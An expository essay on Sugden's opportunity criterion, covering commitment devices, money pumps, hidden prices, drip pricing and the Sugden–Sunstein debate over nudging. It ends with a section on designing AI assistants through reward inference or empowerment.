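The Individual Opportunity Criterion can accommodate commitment devices, because a commitment device is itself an option. When the bank began offering a restricted account, the 508 clients who turned it down lost nothing, and the 202 who opened one got something they wanted. A defender of the criterion can recommend letting banks offer such accounts and having courts enforce them.

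The opportunity criterion works better as advice about institutions than as a claim about what is in each person's interest. A client who opens an account that restricts her later choices thinks she will be better off with fewer options. If she is right, then on the day she signs, having more opportunity in the future is not in her interest. The criterion supports her freedom to sign but gives her no reason to. This bears out part of Schubert's complaint about self-constraint in *Opportunity and preference learning*.

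People also cannot buy some restrictions for themselves alone. A traveller at O'Hare cannot pay for a route to her gate that avoids the smell of cinnamon buns unless the airport moves the bun stand for everyone. If she asks the airport to move it, she has to consider the travellers who like the buns.

Sugden has a stronger reply here, that people must acknowledge an error before an adviser can recommend a rule to correct it. He applies this condition to regulations requiring carmakers to meet average fuel-efficiency standards. Sunstein supports these regulations partly because he thinks buyers give too little attention to running costs, even when they are on the label. Sugden asks whether buyers themselves believe they make this mistake. If they don't, an adviser who has to justify the regulations to them cannot use it as a reason.

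A compulsory savings lock would face the same objection. If 28 people in 100 would choose a lock and 72 would not, a law that imposes one on everybody has to be justified to the 72. Ashraf and colleagues warn against using their results to predict the effects of a compulsory pension scheme, because the account may have affected volunteers differently than it would affect others. Voluntary locks avoid the objection, but they don't help people who don't realise they need one.

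Sugden's case against general restrictions would be easier to make if acknowledged self-control problems were rare. The experiments justify his concession that he assumed this too casually in his book. Even allowing for the kind of noise Carrera and colleagues found, it is hard to believe that none of the Indian workers who accepted lower pay for poor output, and none of the smokers who risked their savings, recognised a self-control problem in themselves. But the experiments do not support the idea that most people want to be restricted.

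Following the same people for longer would give better evidence. Suppose a bank charged a small fee for an account that restricted withdrawals, also offered one that encouraged spending, and asked clients every year whether they wanted to renew. It would be hard to describe people as confused if they kept paying for the restricted account and never took the other. If many of them were also tempted to spend the money and still glad they couldn't, that would count heavily against the claim that more opportunity is always in a person's interest.

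The later views of the people who declined matter as much. If most of them said a year later that they wished they had signed, low take-up would no longer support Sudgen's view that few people have such a problem. If most were glad they had kept their options, the case for restricting everyone would be weak, even if the lock would have made them richer.

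## Does the criterion excuse firms that profit from mistakes?

People who foresee their own inconsistency may pay for a commitment device, while those who don't may pay someone who takes advantage of it. Suppose Paula's preferences form a cycle, like those of the woman comparing three flats. She prefers poster B to poster A, C to B, and A to C, and she starts with A. A dealer charges her £1 per swap to trade A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She now has A again and £3 less.

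Economists call this a money pump. Paula might avoid it by stopping at C once she sees where the swaps are heading. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, showed that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still not be open to money pumps. But some people do get caught, and a theory that values their freedom to trade seems to give no reason to object to the dealer.

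### When dealers compete

In his 2004 paper, Sugden modelled an economy in which rational arbitrageurs, who act only for profit, compete to trade with consumers whose choices may be inconsistent. In equilibrium, the economy satisfies his opportunity criterion. He suggests that competition makes the overall effects of money pumps benign.

Suppose Paula has two neighbours with the same tastes, one who owns B and one who owns C. Each of the three wants a poster that one of the others has. If they can trade only through the dealer, each pays him £1 for a swap and he earns £3. They could instead pass the posters round in a circle and pay nothing. That exchange is feasible, but the dealer's terms rule it out and give none of them anything better, so the economy fails the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion.

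Now a second dealer offers the same swaps for 80p. The first cuts his fee to 60p, and they keep undercutting each other until the fee only covers the cost of arranging a swap. If that cost is zero, all three posters trade at the same price and the economy passes. Paula may still go round the circle, but she no longer loses money. If each swap costs 10p to arrange, a full circle costs her 30p. An economist who measures preference satisfaction might call that a waste, but by Sugden's criterion she was free to make three swaps she wanted at the time.

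This argument requires Paula to notice the cheaper dealer. In *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, Gaudeul and Sugden (2009) explicitly state that competitive markets serve people with inconsistent preferences well on the condition that they buy only at the lowest posted price and sell only at the highest. Gaudeul and Sugden accept that this defence of markets is in doubt if consumers' limited reasoning obstructs price competition.

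Many markets seem to violate the condition. Hotels add fees at checkout, phone companies offer tariffs that few customers can compare, and tobacco companies sell cigarettes to people who wish they could stop smoking. These customers all buy voluntarily, so the criterion would excuse all these firms if every voluntary sale counted as a successful use of opportunity.

### Cheap printers and expensive ink

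Competition does not always remove the problem. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), studied products with extras that some buyers overlook when they choose. They report that the ink used over an ink-jet printer's life cost ten times as much as the printer, but only 3 per cent of owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website, customers had to click through more pages to find this cost than anything else about the printer.

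In an invented version of their model, a printer costs £100 to make and the ink costs nothing. Half the buyers forget about ink and later pay £80 for it. The other half expect it to be expensive and avoid it by printing less at home, a nuisance they would pay £20 to escape. Firms earn an average of £40 per customer from ink, so competition pushes the printer's price down to £60. Another firm then offers a printer for £100 with free ink.

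| | £60 printer, £80 ink | £100 printer, free ink |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to a forgetful buyer | £140 | £100 |
| Total cost to a careful buyer, including the nuisance | £80 | £100 |

If the new firm advertises to warn forgetful buyers about its competitors' ink, those who understand the warning become careful buyers, who do better with the competitors' £60 printer. The firm therefore teaches its competitors' customers how to save money but wins none of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Because of it, no firm has a reason to educate buyers, even if advertising is free.

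The trap works only if enough people forget about ink. If one buyer in ten forgot, firms would earn an average of £8 per buyer from ink and charge £92 for a printer. A careful buyer's total cost would be £112, including the £20 cost of avoiding the ink charge, so she would choose the honest firm. In the model, hidden prices can survive when the share of forgetful buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extra divided by its price. In this example, the threshold is 20/80, or a quarter.

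People do learn. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in fees the longer they stay with their bank. But new customers keep arriving, some existing ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

Printer makers earn no excess profit in this example, because the money they take from forgetful buyers pays for careful buyers' discounts. The market still fails Sugden's strong criterion, mainly because careful buyers put up with £20 of nuisance to avoid ink that costs nothing to make. A careful buyer and a firm would both gain if the firm sold her the ink for £10, but its prices rule that out. The forgetful buyer's £140 bill does not count as a failure in itself, because she was free to do what the careful buyer did.

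### Making prices easier to compare

Sugden does not defend firms that confuse their customers. Collins (2018), reviewing the book in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, says that Sugden recognises a problem of "obfuscation", such as needlessly complicated prices, advertised bargains available only in tiny quantities, and offers that expire before customers have time to look elsewhere. The book's remedies leave people free to buy what they like. The government could make printer companies quote a combined price for a printer and its cartridges, without making anyone buy them together. It could also give customers a cooling-off period after they accept an offer that was about to expire.

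Sugden can justify such rules without judging what people want. If shoppers cannot tell which of five suppliers is cheapest, each supplier can raise its price without losing many customers. Everyone's money then buys less, whatever they would have spent it on. The rules resemble competition law, which also protects buyers whether or not their purchases are good for them.

Some rules make comparison easier by taking options away. Gaudeul and Sugden mention that, until 2009, European Union rules allowed firms to sell many packaged goods only in certain sizes. Other EU rules require shops to display the price per unit of weight or volume. By Sugden's criterion, unit prices are the better solution, because shoppers can compare the packets and still buy an unusual size.

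Gaudeul and Sugden asked whether markets could develop common ways of stating prices without regulation. They imagine a driver who has just come off a ferry at Dover and sees three filling stations. The first charges £1.05 a litre, the second £4.75 a gallon and the third £4.76 a gallon. She can't convert litres to gallons, but she can see that £4.75 is less than £4.76, so she picks the station that charges £4.75.

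This is less foolish than it looks, because if the prices are random, the cheaper of two stations probably charges less than a single station she knows nothing about. Here she gets the lowest price, since £1.05 a litre is about £4.77 a gallon.

If many drivers choose this way, a station that states its price differently from the others will lose customers. Drivers can easily compare stations that use the common unit, so those stations have to compete on price, which gives drivers even more reason to trust the unit. Gaudeul and Sugden show that a market can settle into an equilibrium in which firms state prices the same way and set them competitively. They think some conventions already work like this. Guests at mid-range hotels, for instance, expect to pay for minibar drinks but not for using the coffee maker.

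### Do shoppers favour comparable prices?

The theory depends on people favouring offers they can compare, and Sugden's own experiment suggests that they may do the opposite. In *Do consumers take advantage of common pricing standards?*, Sugden and Zheng asked 171 people, mostly students at the University of East Anglia, to find the cheapest of 24 offers. Participants earned more if they paid less, and they could not use a calculator or write anything down. Each offer had a list price and instructions for working out the final price, such as taking 95 per cent of the list price. If two offers had the same instructions, participants could tell without arithmetic that the one with the lower list price was cheaper.

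The instructions were the same for all 24 offers in some tasks, for eight of them in others, and for none in the rest. The table gives the percentage of people who found the cheapest offer.

| How to work out the final price | All 24 comparable | 8 comparable | None comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a percentage | 86.0 | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Take a percentage, then add a charge | 84.8 | 21.6 | 27.5 |
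| Take a percentage twice | 81.9 | 19.3 | 20.5 |

Having eight comparable offers helped only a little with the simplest calculation and not at all with the others. If people had ignored the other sixteen offers and taken the cheapest of the eight, their choice would have ranked between second and third cheapest of all 24 on average. The offers they chose had average ranks between 4.5 and 7.1 and probably took at least three minutes longer to find.

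The comparable offers made up a third of the total but received only 17 to 29 per cent of the choices. Most people looked at them first, found the cheapest and discarded the other seven. They then compared it with the remaining sixteen, giving it no extra credit for being the cheapest of eight. Because people made arithmetic mistakes, one of the sixteen often looked cheaper. If real shoppers behave like this, a firm can lose customers by making its prices easy to compare.

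Crosetto and Gaudeul (2011), in *Do Consumers Prefer Offers That Are Easy to Compare?*, got a more encouraging result. They conclude that enough of their participants favoured comparable offers to deter firms from making prices needlessly complex. Participants had limited time to buy paint to cover a square, and saw prices for covering areas of various shapes. Sugden and Zheng suggest that people may be more willing to ignore offers that are hard to compare when they are short of time, or when they have to judge shapes rather than do arithmetic.

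Two laboratory experiments with opposite results are weak support for relying on markets to make prices comparable. More competition may not help either. In the model in *A More General Model of Price Complexity* (Chioveanu, 2018), firms become more likely to use complex prices as the number of competitors grows. The industry's profits can then approach either their highest or their lowest level, depending on how complexity confuses buyers.

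### Fees that nobody can avoid

The criterion is clearest when buyers cannot know the full price while comparing offers. A firm that uses drip pricing advertises a low price and adds compulsory charges during checkout. An £80 hotel room with a compulsory £20 cleaning fee costs £100. Stating the fee separately makes the room harder to compare with one advertised at £95, without giving guests another option.

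Gaudeul and Sugden describe an extreme case on Pricewatch, a search engine for computer parts. Some firms listed a memory module for $1 and charged $40 for shipping and handling at checkout. To keep its comparisons useful, Pricewatch made sellers offer a standard form of shipping and capped what they could charge for it. It also warned customers about firms that did not list a shipping charge. The ticket-resale site StubHub ran an experiment in which some customers saw fees only at checkout. They spent more than customers who saw the fees from the start, partly because they chose better seats.

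Since April 2025, British law has required traders to include compulsory charges in the price they advertise. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect the following month requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to show the total, including compulsory fees, when they advertise a price. Both let firms charge separately for optional extras. Sugden and Zheng similarly argue that separate prices expand choice unless the extras are unavoidable. For example, a hotel guest who does not want breakfast has good reason to want a price that excludes it.

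Neither rule would solve the printer problem, because buyers can avoid the ink. A hotel can also replace a compulsory fee with an optional one that most guests will pay, such as a Wi-Fi charge.

### Prices that buyers overlook

Suppose a bank prints its overdraft charge clearly on the first page of a leaflet, and a customer doesn't read that page. She could have known the charge, so she has the same opportunity set as a customer who read the page. Sugden's responsible person would treat any resulting charge as her own doing.

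Better disclosure may not help her much. Gabaix and Laibson also considered a version of their model in which everyone can see every price at no cost, but forgetful buyers still do not think about the extra. The results were almost the same. They report that disclosure rules for credit cards and mortgages have had mixed success. In one experiment they cite, business students avoided expensive investment funds only when researchers explicitly pointed out the fees.

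This supports critics like Dold and colleagues, who think opportunity alone is not enough. A customer who can't understand a tariff gains little from being free to choose it. A government could go further and control the price. Gu and Wenzel (2017), in *Consumer confusion, obfuscation and price regulation*, find that a price cap can make pricing more transparent in a market of two firms with different costs.

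But price controls can be hard to justify to every citizen. If a law made printer companies supply ink at cost, competition would raise the price of a printer to £100. Forgetful buyers would pay £40 less than before, but careful buyers would be £20 worse off. An adviser could tell careful buyers that they may be forgetful about other things, such as bank charges, and may benefit from similar rules there, although a person who is careful about everything would still lose.

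Other critics worry that Sugden's reply permits too much regulation. Gabaix and Laibson find evidence of exploitation but doubt that regulators can do much about it, partly because a bank account has no single cost figure comparable to a printer's cost per page. They also worry that forcing printer companies to accept competitors' cartridges would discourage innovation, and that limits on mark-ups often do more harm than good.

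Regulators may also find it hard to tell confusion from variety, as an article in The Conversation points out. It mentions an Australian case against the maker of Nurofen, which sold the same painkiller in separate packs for different kinds of pain. The packaging was misleading, so the regulator did not need to ask what buyers wanted. If the packs had stated plainly that the contents were identical, some people might still have paid more for the one labelled "migraine". A regulator who called the difference spurious would then be assuming that the label should not matter to those buyers. Sugden's defence of regulation was meant to avoid such assumptions, which are safest for identical products such as electricity.

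### Products designed to be hard to resist

In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled customers in Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. The criterion gives grounds for objecting to both practices, whether or not Prime is worth the money. A customer who never agreed to subscribe has not made a voluntary exchange, and one who has to get through several screens to cancel has fewer opportunities than one who can cancel with a single click.

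The criterion is less helpful if the customer knows the terms, can leave at any time, and wants the product only because of its design. Suppose a company tests hundreds of versions of a free phone game and releases the one that people find hardest to stop playing. The game adds an option to each player's opportunity set, and the company has hidden nothing about it. Sugden was content to buy a chilled drink that he would have ignored on a lower shelf, and a player could be just as content to play the game.

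Some players wish they could stop. In his reply to Schubert's *Opportunity and preference learning*, Sugden accepts that people may want outside help to resist harmful and addictive products, and that an adviser to citizens has to take such wishes seriously. He adds that, because people can also buy ways around a restriction, some restrictions may work only if the law bans certain voluntary transactions. He says his criterion may need amending to deal with such cases.

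That concession does not cover a player who spends four hours a day on the game, never wishes she could stop, and would not have missed it if it had never existed. Someone who thinks she is wasting her time can tell her so, but the criterion gives no reason to restrict the game for her sake. This holds even if the designers set out to make her want it, because the criterion depends on what she is free to do, not on why she wants to do it.

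## Does an opportunity view rule out nudging?

The designers of a phone game can change what people want without removing any of their options. A government can do the same to improve people's health, for instance by telling its canteens to put the fruit in front of the cake. This is a nudge, a change in presentation that steers choice without removing options or changing their cost much. Sugden rejects the usual justification for nudging, but his own criterion may not give him grounds to do so.

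### Someone has to arrange the food

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, defend an approach in which planners steer people towards choices that will make them better off, but leave them free to opt out. In one of their examples, employers invited workers to put part of their future pay rises into savings. Workers could leave the scheme at any time. Many joined, few left, and savings rose significantly.

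In their view, opponents of paternalism wrongly assume that people almost always choose in their own best interest, or at least better than anyone else could choose for them. For example, a novice playing chess against an expert will make bad moves that a few hints would improve. Opponents also wrongly think that paternalism always involves coercion, but moving the fruit doesn't force anyone to eat it.

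Their boldest claim is that paternalism often has no workable alternative. The cafeteria director, whose customers tend to take what they see first, could order the food in four ways:

1. She could feature what she thinks would make customers best off.
2. She could choose the order at random.
3. She could try to make customers as obese as possible.
4. She could give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own.

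Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would recommend arranging the food at random or to make customers obese. An opponent of paternalism will want to give customers what they would choose on their own, but that may depend on the order of the food. The remaining option is to choose the order that is best for their welfare. Governments face the same problem, because contract law needs default rules and these affect what people choose. Sunstein and Thaler therefore call the anti-paternalist position "a literal nonstarter".

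The argument does show that the director can't avoid influencing her customers. But Sunstein and Thaler define a policy as paternalistic if it tries to make choosers better off, and a director who draws lots is not trying to do that. They reach their conclusion by counting any intervention that affects people's choices as a kind of paternalism. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, uses a narrower definition from Le Grand and New, under which a government is paternalistic towards someone if it intends to correct her failure of judgement for her own good. The director can easily avoid that intention.

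### What else could the director be doing?

Some behavioural economists argue that incoherent preferences make paternalism inevitable because somebody has to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority. Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, replies that markets work by mutual advantage, which does not require coherent preferences. A cafeteria director needs to identify a customer's true preference only if she has taken responsibility for that customer's welfare.

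Sunstein and Thaler's list leaves out the aims of most caterers, who want to sell food at a profit and keep the queue moving. The seaside café owner who bought extra crab for a sunny Saturday was trying to predict what people would want, without asking whether it was good for them. Sugden calls this entrepreneurship rather than paternalism.

Sunstein and Thaler accept that competition limits what a cafeteria director can do, since healthy but terrible food will lose customers. They add that she still has some freedom when customers have no firm preferences. If she earns 90p on a slice of cake and 30p on an apple, she may use that freedom to put the cake first. Anyone who cares about the customers' health will prefer a benevolent director, but an opponent of paternalism can consistently accept the profit-seeking one without believing that any layout is neutral.

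This answer works less well for a government, which has nothing to sell when it sets the default for a pension. It could require everyone to choose, but Sunstein and Thaler point out that some people would rather not, and that forcing them is paternalistic too. A default can also be defended as convenient. Suppose 80 of 100 employees join a pension plan when their employer makes them choose. If the employer then enrols everyone automatically, only the 20 who don't want to join have to fill in a form, instead of all 100. An adviser can recommend this default to the employees without claiming that any of them has made a mistake. However, the figure of 80 may depend on how the employer asked.

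### The same options in a different order

Thaler and Sunstein add that people must be able to avoid a nudge easily and cheaply. A nudge therefore leaves a person's opportunity set almost unchanged. A customer who can have cake or fruit at £2 each has the same two options whichever is at the front. The two layouts are equally good for her by the Individual Opportunity Criterion. The Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion does not distinguish between them either, because it takes the context of people's choices as given.

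So Sugden can't use either criterion to condemn a director who puts the fruit first, or one who puts the cake first in the hope of making her customers obese. The criteria matter only if avoiding the nudge becomes difficult. If an employee has to post three forms and wait a month to leave a pension plan, her opportunity set has shrunk, but by Thaler and Sunstein's definition the plan is no longer a mere nudge.

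Sugden's objection comes from his contractarian premise that an adviser must justify a policy to the people it affects. He complains that Thaler and Sunstein's planner acts as a "guardian" towards people in general, even though she does not restrict them. A customer could be content with her apple and still resent someone else's decision that her taste for cake was an error. Brennan and Kliemt suspect that Sugden relies on a norm of respect between people, and their suspicion seems most justified here, because he has few other grounds for objecting if the options haven't changed. Someone who rejects the norm could accept all of Sugden's theorems about markets and still support nudging.

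### The small print

The contractarian premise allows some policies that correct mistakes. Bernheim suggested that behavioural economists could restate much of their advice as advice to citizens, and Sugden partly agrees. Citizens must acknowledge the error that a policy is meant to correct, so the adviser has to tell them about it and then show them that, if they accept that they make this error, the policy serves their interests.

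His example of a policy that meets this requirement concerns insurance. Suppose a home insurance contract has 40 clauses, and one of them excludes flood damage. Most customers will probably admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew. A customer who admits this has reason to approve of a regulator who works out which clauses matter most and makes insurers display them prominently. She can still buy the same policies, and the regulator does not tell her how much cover she needs. The regulator must judge which clauses are important, but she might gladly hand over that task.

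### The fuel bill

Fuel-economy mandates, the efficiency standards for carmakers that Sunstein supports, are a harder case. They can make inefficient models dearer or drive them off the market. In an invented example, a buyer compares two cars:

| | Price | Fuel per year | Price plus five years' fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less efficient car | $25,000 | $2,000 | $35,000 |
| More efficient car | $26,500 | $1,500 | $34,000 |

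A car buyer chooses the less efficient model, although the other would save her $1,000 over five years. She has probably seen the figures, because the label on American cars gives the annual fuel cost and the five-year cost or saving compared with an average vehicle. According to Public Seminar (2023), such a label should in principle solve the problem if it is designed to counter present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to the future. Sunstein thinks that labels are not enough and that a mandate gives buyers what they really want.

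But the buyer may have had reasons to choose the less efficient car. If she plans to keep it for only two years, the efficient car would cost her $1,500 more and save her $1,000 in fuel, so she would lose money unless its higher resale value made up the difference. She may also like the bigger engine. Sugden thinks a contractarian argument for mandates "cannot get off the ground" unless car buyers acknowledge that they neglect the information on the label.

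If this buyer says that she never thought about fuel, the adviser can argue for a mandate, though she might reply that she would rather have a bigger label. A mandate removes options or makes them more expensive, so the Individual Opportunity Criterion does count against it. The adviser would still have to justify the mandate to other buyers who read the label carefully and wanted the less efficient car anyway.

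Citizens can also support a mandate to protect themselves from pollution, which doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake. Public Seminar recommends corrective taxes to address pollution and labels to address buyers' own mistakes. Sunstein has argued that mandates may do better than carbon taxes once the analyst counts buyers' savings. Suppose the more efficient car also prevents $600 of pollution damage. An analyst who counts the fuel savings finds benefits of $3,100 for an extra cost of $1,500. If she leaves them out because the buyer turned them down, the benefits fall to $600, which is less than the extra cost.

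Sunstein proposes in *Hayekian behavioral economics* that officials decide which savings to count by looking at what people choose under favourable conditions. For example, they could study buyers who are consistent, well informed, free of present bias and attentive to all the costs. Sugden (2023) answers in *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?* that this is the 2003 approach under a new name. Sugden (2023) has also sketched a form of cost–benefit analysis that counts only effects not transmitted through voluntary interactions. It would include the pollution but presumably not the savings on a car that a buyer was free to choose.

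### Are some errors too obvious to need a theory?

In the 2021 symposium, Sunstein gave what he called a "brisk" response to Sugden's critique. In Sugden's rough paraphrase, Sunstein argued that people's errors are so obvious, and the effects on their welfare so clear, that economists don't need to define either, and that the cases are too important to wait until someone solves the conceptual problems. Sugden found this frustrating because his critique was about behavioural economists' own written explanations of how they reach their recommendations.

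Sunstein's reply is convincing for some cases. Nobody needs a theory of error to see that a household has made a mistake if it switches electricity supplier to save money and ends up paying more. But the household would readily agree, so the case meets Sugden's requirement. Sunstein and Sugden disagree only about errors that seem obvious to observers but not to the people who make them. The car buyer who likes her big engine might be making such an error, but we can't tell from the label and the receipt.

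However, people can make a mistake and deny it. A man who has lost his savings to a fraudster may insist for years that the investment will make money. Sugden's requirement is therefore a poor test of whether someone has made an error, and makes more sense as a condition on what an adviser can justify to that person.

### As judged by whom?

Thaler and Sunstein try to avoid this conflict by promising to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a later book, Thaler complained that critics kept missing this clause, and wrote that he and Sunstein only wanted to reduce what people themselves would call errors. Sugden argues that they switch between two meanings of the clause.

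On one reading, a person's judgement is what she would choose if she made no errors. Thaler and Sunstein can apply this reading to almost any case, including a man who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks he eats sensibly. But it is they who have judged his diet to be a mistake, not the man himself, so Sugden thinks that the clause, read this way, does nothing to answer the charge of paternalism.

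On the other reading, the person already accepts that she is acting against her better judgement. Thaler once put out a bowl of cashew nuts for his dinner guests. When he saw that they were spoiling their appetites, he took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that these guests wanted the nudge, but doubts that many cases are like theirs.

Sugden explains his doubt by imagining that he asks Jane, who is seriously overweight, why she chooses cake despite the advice of dieticians. She might say that she resolves not to have it and then can't resist. Or she might say that she will change her diet when she is older, that her friends eat just as badly, that her fat grandparents lived to a great age, or that expert advice keeps changing. Some of these reasons are bad, but someone who gives them is defending her choice rather than admitting to a lapse. Jane might also say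 that she breaks her resolutions because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about them. Sugden guesses that most people would rather give an answer that defends their choice, but he did not ask anyone.

In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) replies that Sugden misunderstands the clause's purpose. He and Thaler openly embrace a mild paternalism, and the clause limits what planners may do. He compares a nudge to a satellite navigation device, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. Luke, for example, has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so he is glad when his doctor texts him reminders.

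In a 2018 rejoinder, Sugden accepts the case of Luke but not the comparison. He argues that if a navigation device counts as paternalistic, so does a road atlas or a car mechanic, and the term no longer means much.

They disagree more seriously about people whose judgement depends on the nudge. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content either way, so the clause allows both nudges. It would rule out a nudge he later disliked, but Sunstein thinks that to choose between these two, the doctor has to consider Thomas's welfare more directly or find out what informed people usually choose.

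Sugden doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. Just before the operation, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. The clause doesn't determine which of his judgements to respect, because both are his. Sunstein's proposal to look at welfare directly may well help the doctor, but she would then be relying on a judgement that Thomas has not made.

### Approval is not quite consent

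Sunstein also treats the question in Sugden's title as an empirical one. He surveyed about 200 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to find out whether they acknowledge problems of self-control. He first told them that many people believe they have an issue of self-control, "whether large or small", and gave eating, smoking, drinking and saving as examples. He then asked whether they had any such issue themselves. Of those who answered, 55 per cent somewhat agreed, 15 per cent strongly agreed, 22 per cent disagreed and 8 per cent were neutral.

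Sugden objects that this sets a very low standard, and that telling people what many others believe is itself a nudge. Someone who agreed because she saves too little has not said that she wants help with her diet. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves, and mentions a British betting firm that let its 2.7 million online users lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. About 3,000 accounts were locked each week, which is less than 6 per cent of users in a year even if no customer did this twice. But experiments with commitment devices suggest that people can have a problem and still not lock their accounts, so the share of users with a problem is probably higher.

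Sunstein reports that in opinion surveys, strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia and other countries endorse policies that nudge people towards healthy lifestyles. Sugden accepts that these policies are popular, but points out that people may think nudges are good for others and tolerate being nudged themselves as a minor drawback.

Psychologists have tried to separate the two attitudes by changing the wording. In a study of American attitudes, Jung and Mellers (2016) described nudges in terms of their effects on either "people" or "you", and approval was the same. Sunstein takes this as evidence that people want to be nudged themselves. Sugden thinks it is weaker evidence, because the nudges would affect everyone under either description. He also cites a conflicting study, Cornwell and Krantz's *Public policy for thee, but not for me* (2014), which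 found that support for a policy depended on the grammatical person used to justify it.

Suppose 75 out of 100 customers approve of putting the fruit first. Some may want help with their own eating, while others may think their colleagues need it. Only the first reason involves the acknowledgement that Sugden asks for. The 25 who disapprove can still take the cake, so the decision burdens them much less than a ban would, but they can't opt out of seeing the fruit first.

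Sugden's requirement may also miss a common kind of consent. A customer who doesn't much mind what she eats could tell the director to use health as a tie-breaker. She would be agreeing to a nudge without admitting to an error, and a contractarian has no obvious reason to object. Researchers could find out how many people feel this way by explaining how different arrangements of their own canteen are likely to affect them, then asking which they would choose.

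### Mandates, defaults, labels and lessons

The car buyer's case makes it easier to compare policies, because a government could respond to neglected fuel costs in several ways.

| | Effect on her options | How she can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate: carmakers must meet an average standard | Some cars become dearer or disappear | She can't |
| Default: the order form starts with the efficient engine ticked | None, if changing it is easy | By ticking another engine |
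| Disclosure: a label shows fuel costs | None | By ignoring it |
| Training: a free course teaches buyers to estimate running costs | None, but she can compare cars better | By staying away, or by choosing as before |

A mandate needs the strongest justification, since buyers who disagree can't opt out. A default looks much milder, but it may work best on people who don't notice it, and they can hardly have consented to it. The seller could reduce this problem by saying on the form why the efficient engine is already ticked.

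The wording of a disclosure also affects what people choose. Sunstein and Thaler cite research showing that patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of people are alive five years later than if they hear that 10 per cent are dead. Doctors respond to the wording too. Similarly, an efficient car may look more attractive if its label gives the saving as $2,500 over five years instead of $500 a year. Van Emmerick and Dold accept that nobody can present information neutrally, but suggest that lawmakers may need less knowledge to provide it than to nudge. Sunstein counts disclosure as a form of nudge, and by that definition even Sugden favours some nudges, such as prominent insurance clauses.

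Training relies on people thinking about what they are doing. *From nudging to budging* describes nudges as exploiting reflexive thinking, and mentions measures that engage people in deliberation as an alternative or complement to them. A voluntary course fits Sugden's approach well, because the teacher has to address the buyer openly and the buyer may still want the bigger engine at the end. It should also appeal to critics who think people need skills as well as options. But a course takes time, and the people who most need it may not come.

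An opportunity view can allow a nudge that helps people do what they already want to do. Sunstein describes Edna, a professor who thinks that joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but is a little embarrassed that she has never got round to it. She is delighted when the university starts enrolling staff automatically. Because she acknowledges the problem and can leave the plan whenever she likes, an adviser who follows Sugden could recommend the default to her. The adviser would have to give a different reason to a colleague who would rather save for a house and has acknowledged no such problem, such as that automatic enrolment saves paperwork.

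## How can an AI assistant be trained to widen a person's options?

The designer of an AI assistant has a problem much like the cafeteria director's. The assistant must offer help before its user has explained exactly what she wants, and what it offers can change what she does. Most designers train the assistant to estimate the user's goal and then pursue it. Some researchers instead train assistants to increase the user's control over what happens next, which does not require estimating her goal.

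### Estimating what the user wants

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual method as an assistance game. A person and a robot work for the same reward, a numerical score for how well things turn out, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot estimates from her actions what she is trying to achieve and helps her achieve it. A common way to estimate this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a known reward. The inverse method works backwards from a person's actions to the reward she seems to be pursuing.

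Developers of chatbots usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people pick. Then they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly.

Both methods treat choices as evidence of a ranking, as economists do when they infer revealed preferences. Suppose a canteen robot is trying to learn about Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. It starts with no idea which he prefers, and its designers assume that he picks his favourite nine times out of ten. For three days the cake is at the front and Joe takes it. The estimated probability that he prefers cake is then

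0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) ≈ 0.999

For the next three days the fruit is at the front, Joe takes that, and the estimate falls back to 0.5. Another month of the same pattern would not help. The designers assumed that Joe prefers either cake or fruit and sometimes chooses the other by mistake, and did not allow for the possibility that he has no ranking. If they added the position of the food to their model, it would predict his choices very well, but the robot would still have no basis for choosing which to bring him.

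Reward models have a similar difficulty with cyclic preferences like Paula's among the three posters. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because each poster would have to score higher than itself.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, say this kind of inference is hard because people may pursue their goals badly, not know them, or change them. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, similarly distinguish the long-term preferences users express from immediate desires they often regret. If a user asks for help practising her French and then asks the assistant to do the exercises for her, a designer has to decide which request shows what she wants, which is the same problem purifiers have with the snacks.

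### Measuring control in bits

Du and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot mistakenly infers that she wants B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to increase her control would open both B and C. Opening the others would not give her more control, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

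The measure behind this example is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence the future states of its world. Formally, it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that a channel such as a telephone line can carry. Here the channel runs from a person's actions to the state of the world afterwards. If *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the resulting state, then

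empowerment = the maximum of *I*(*A*; *S*) over all ways of choosing *A*

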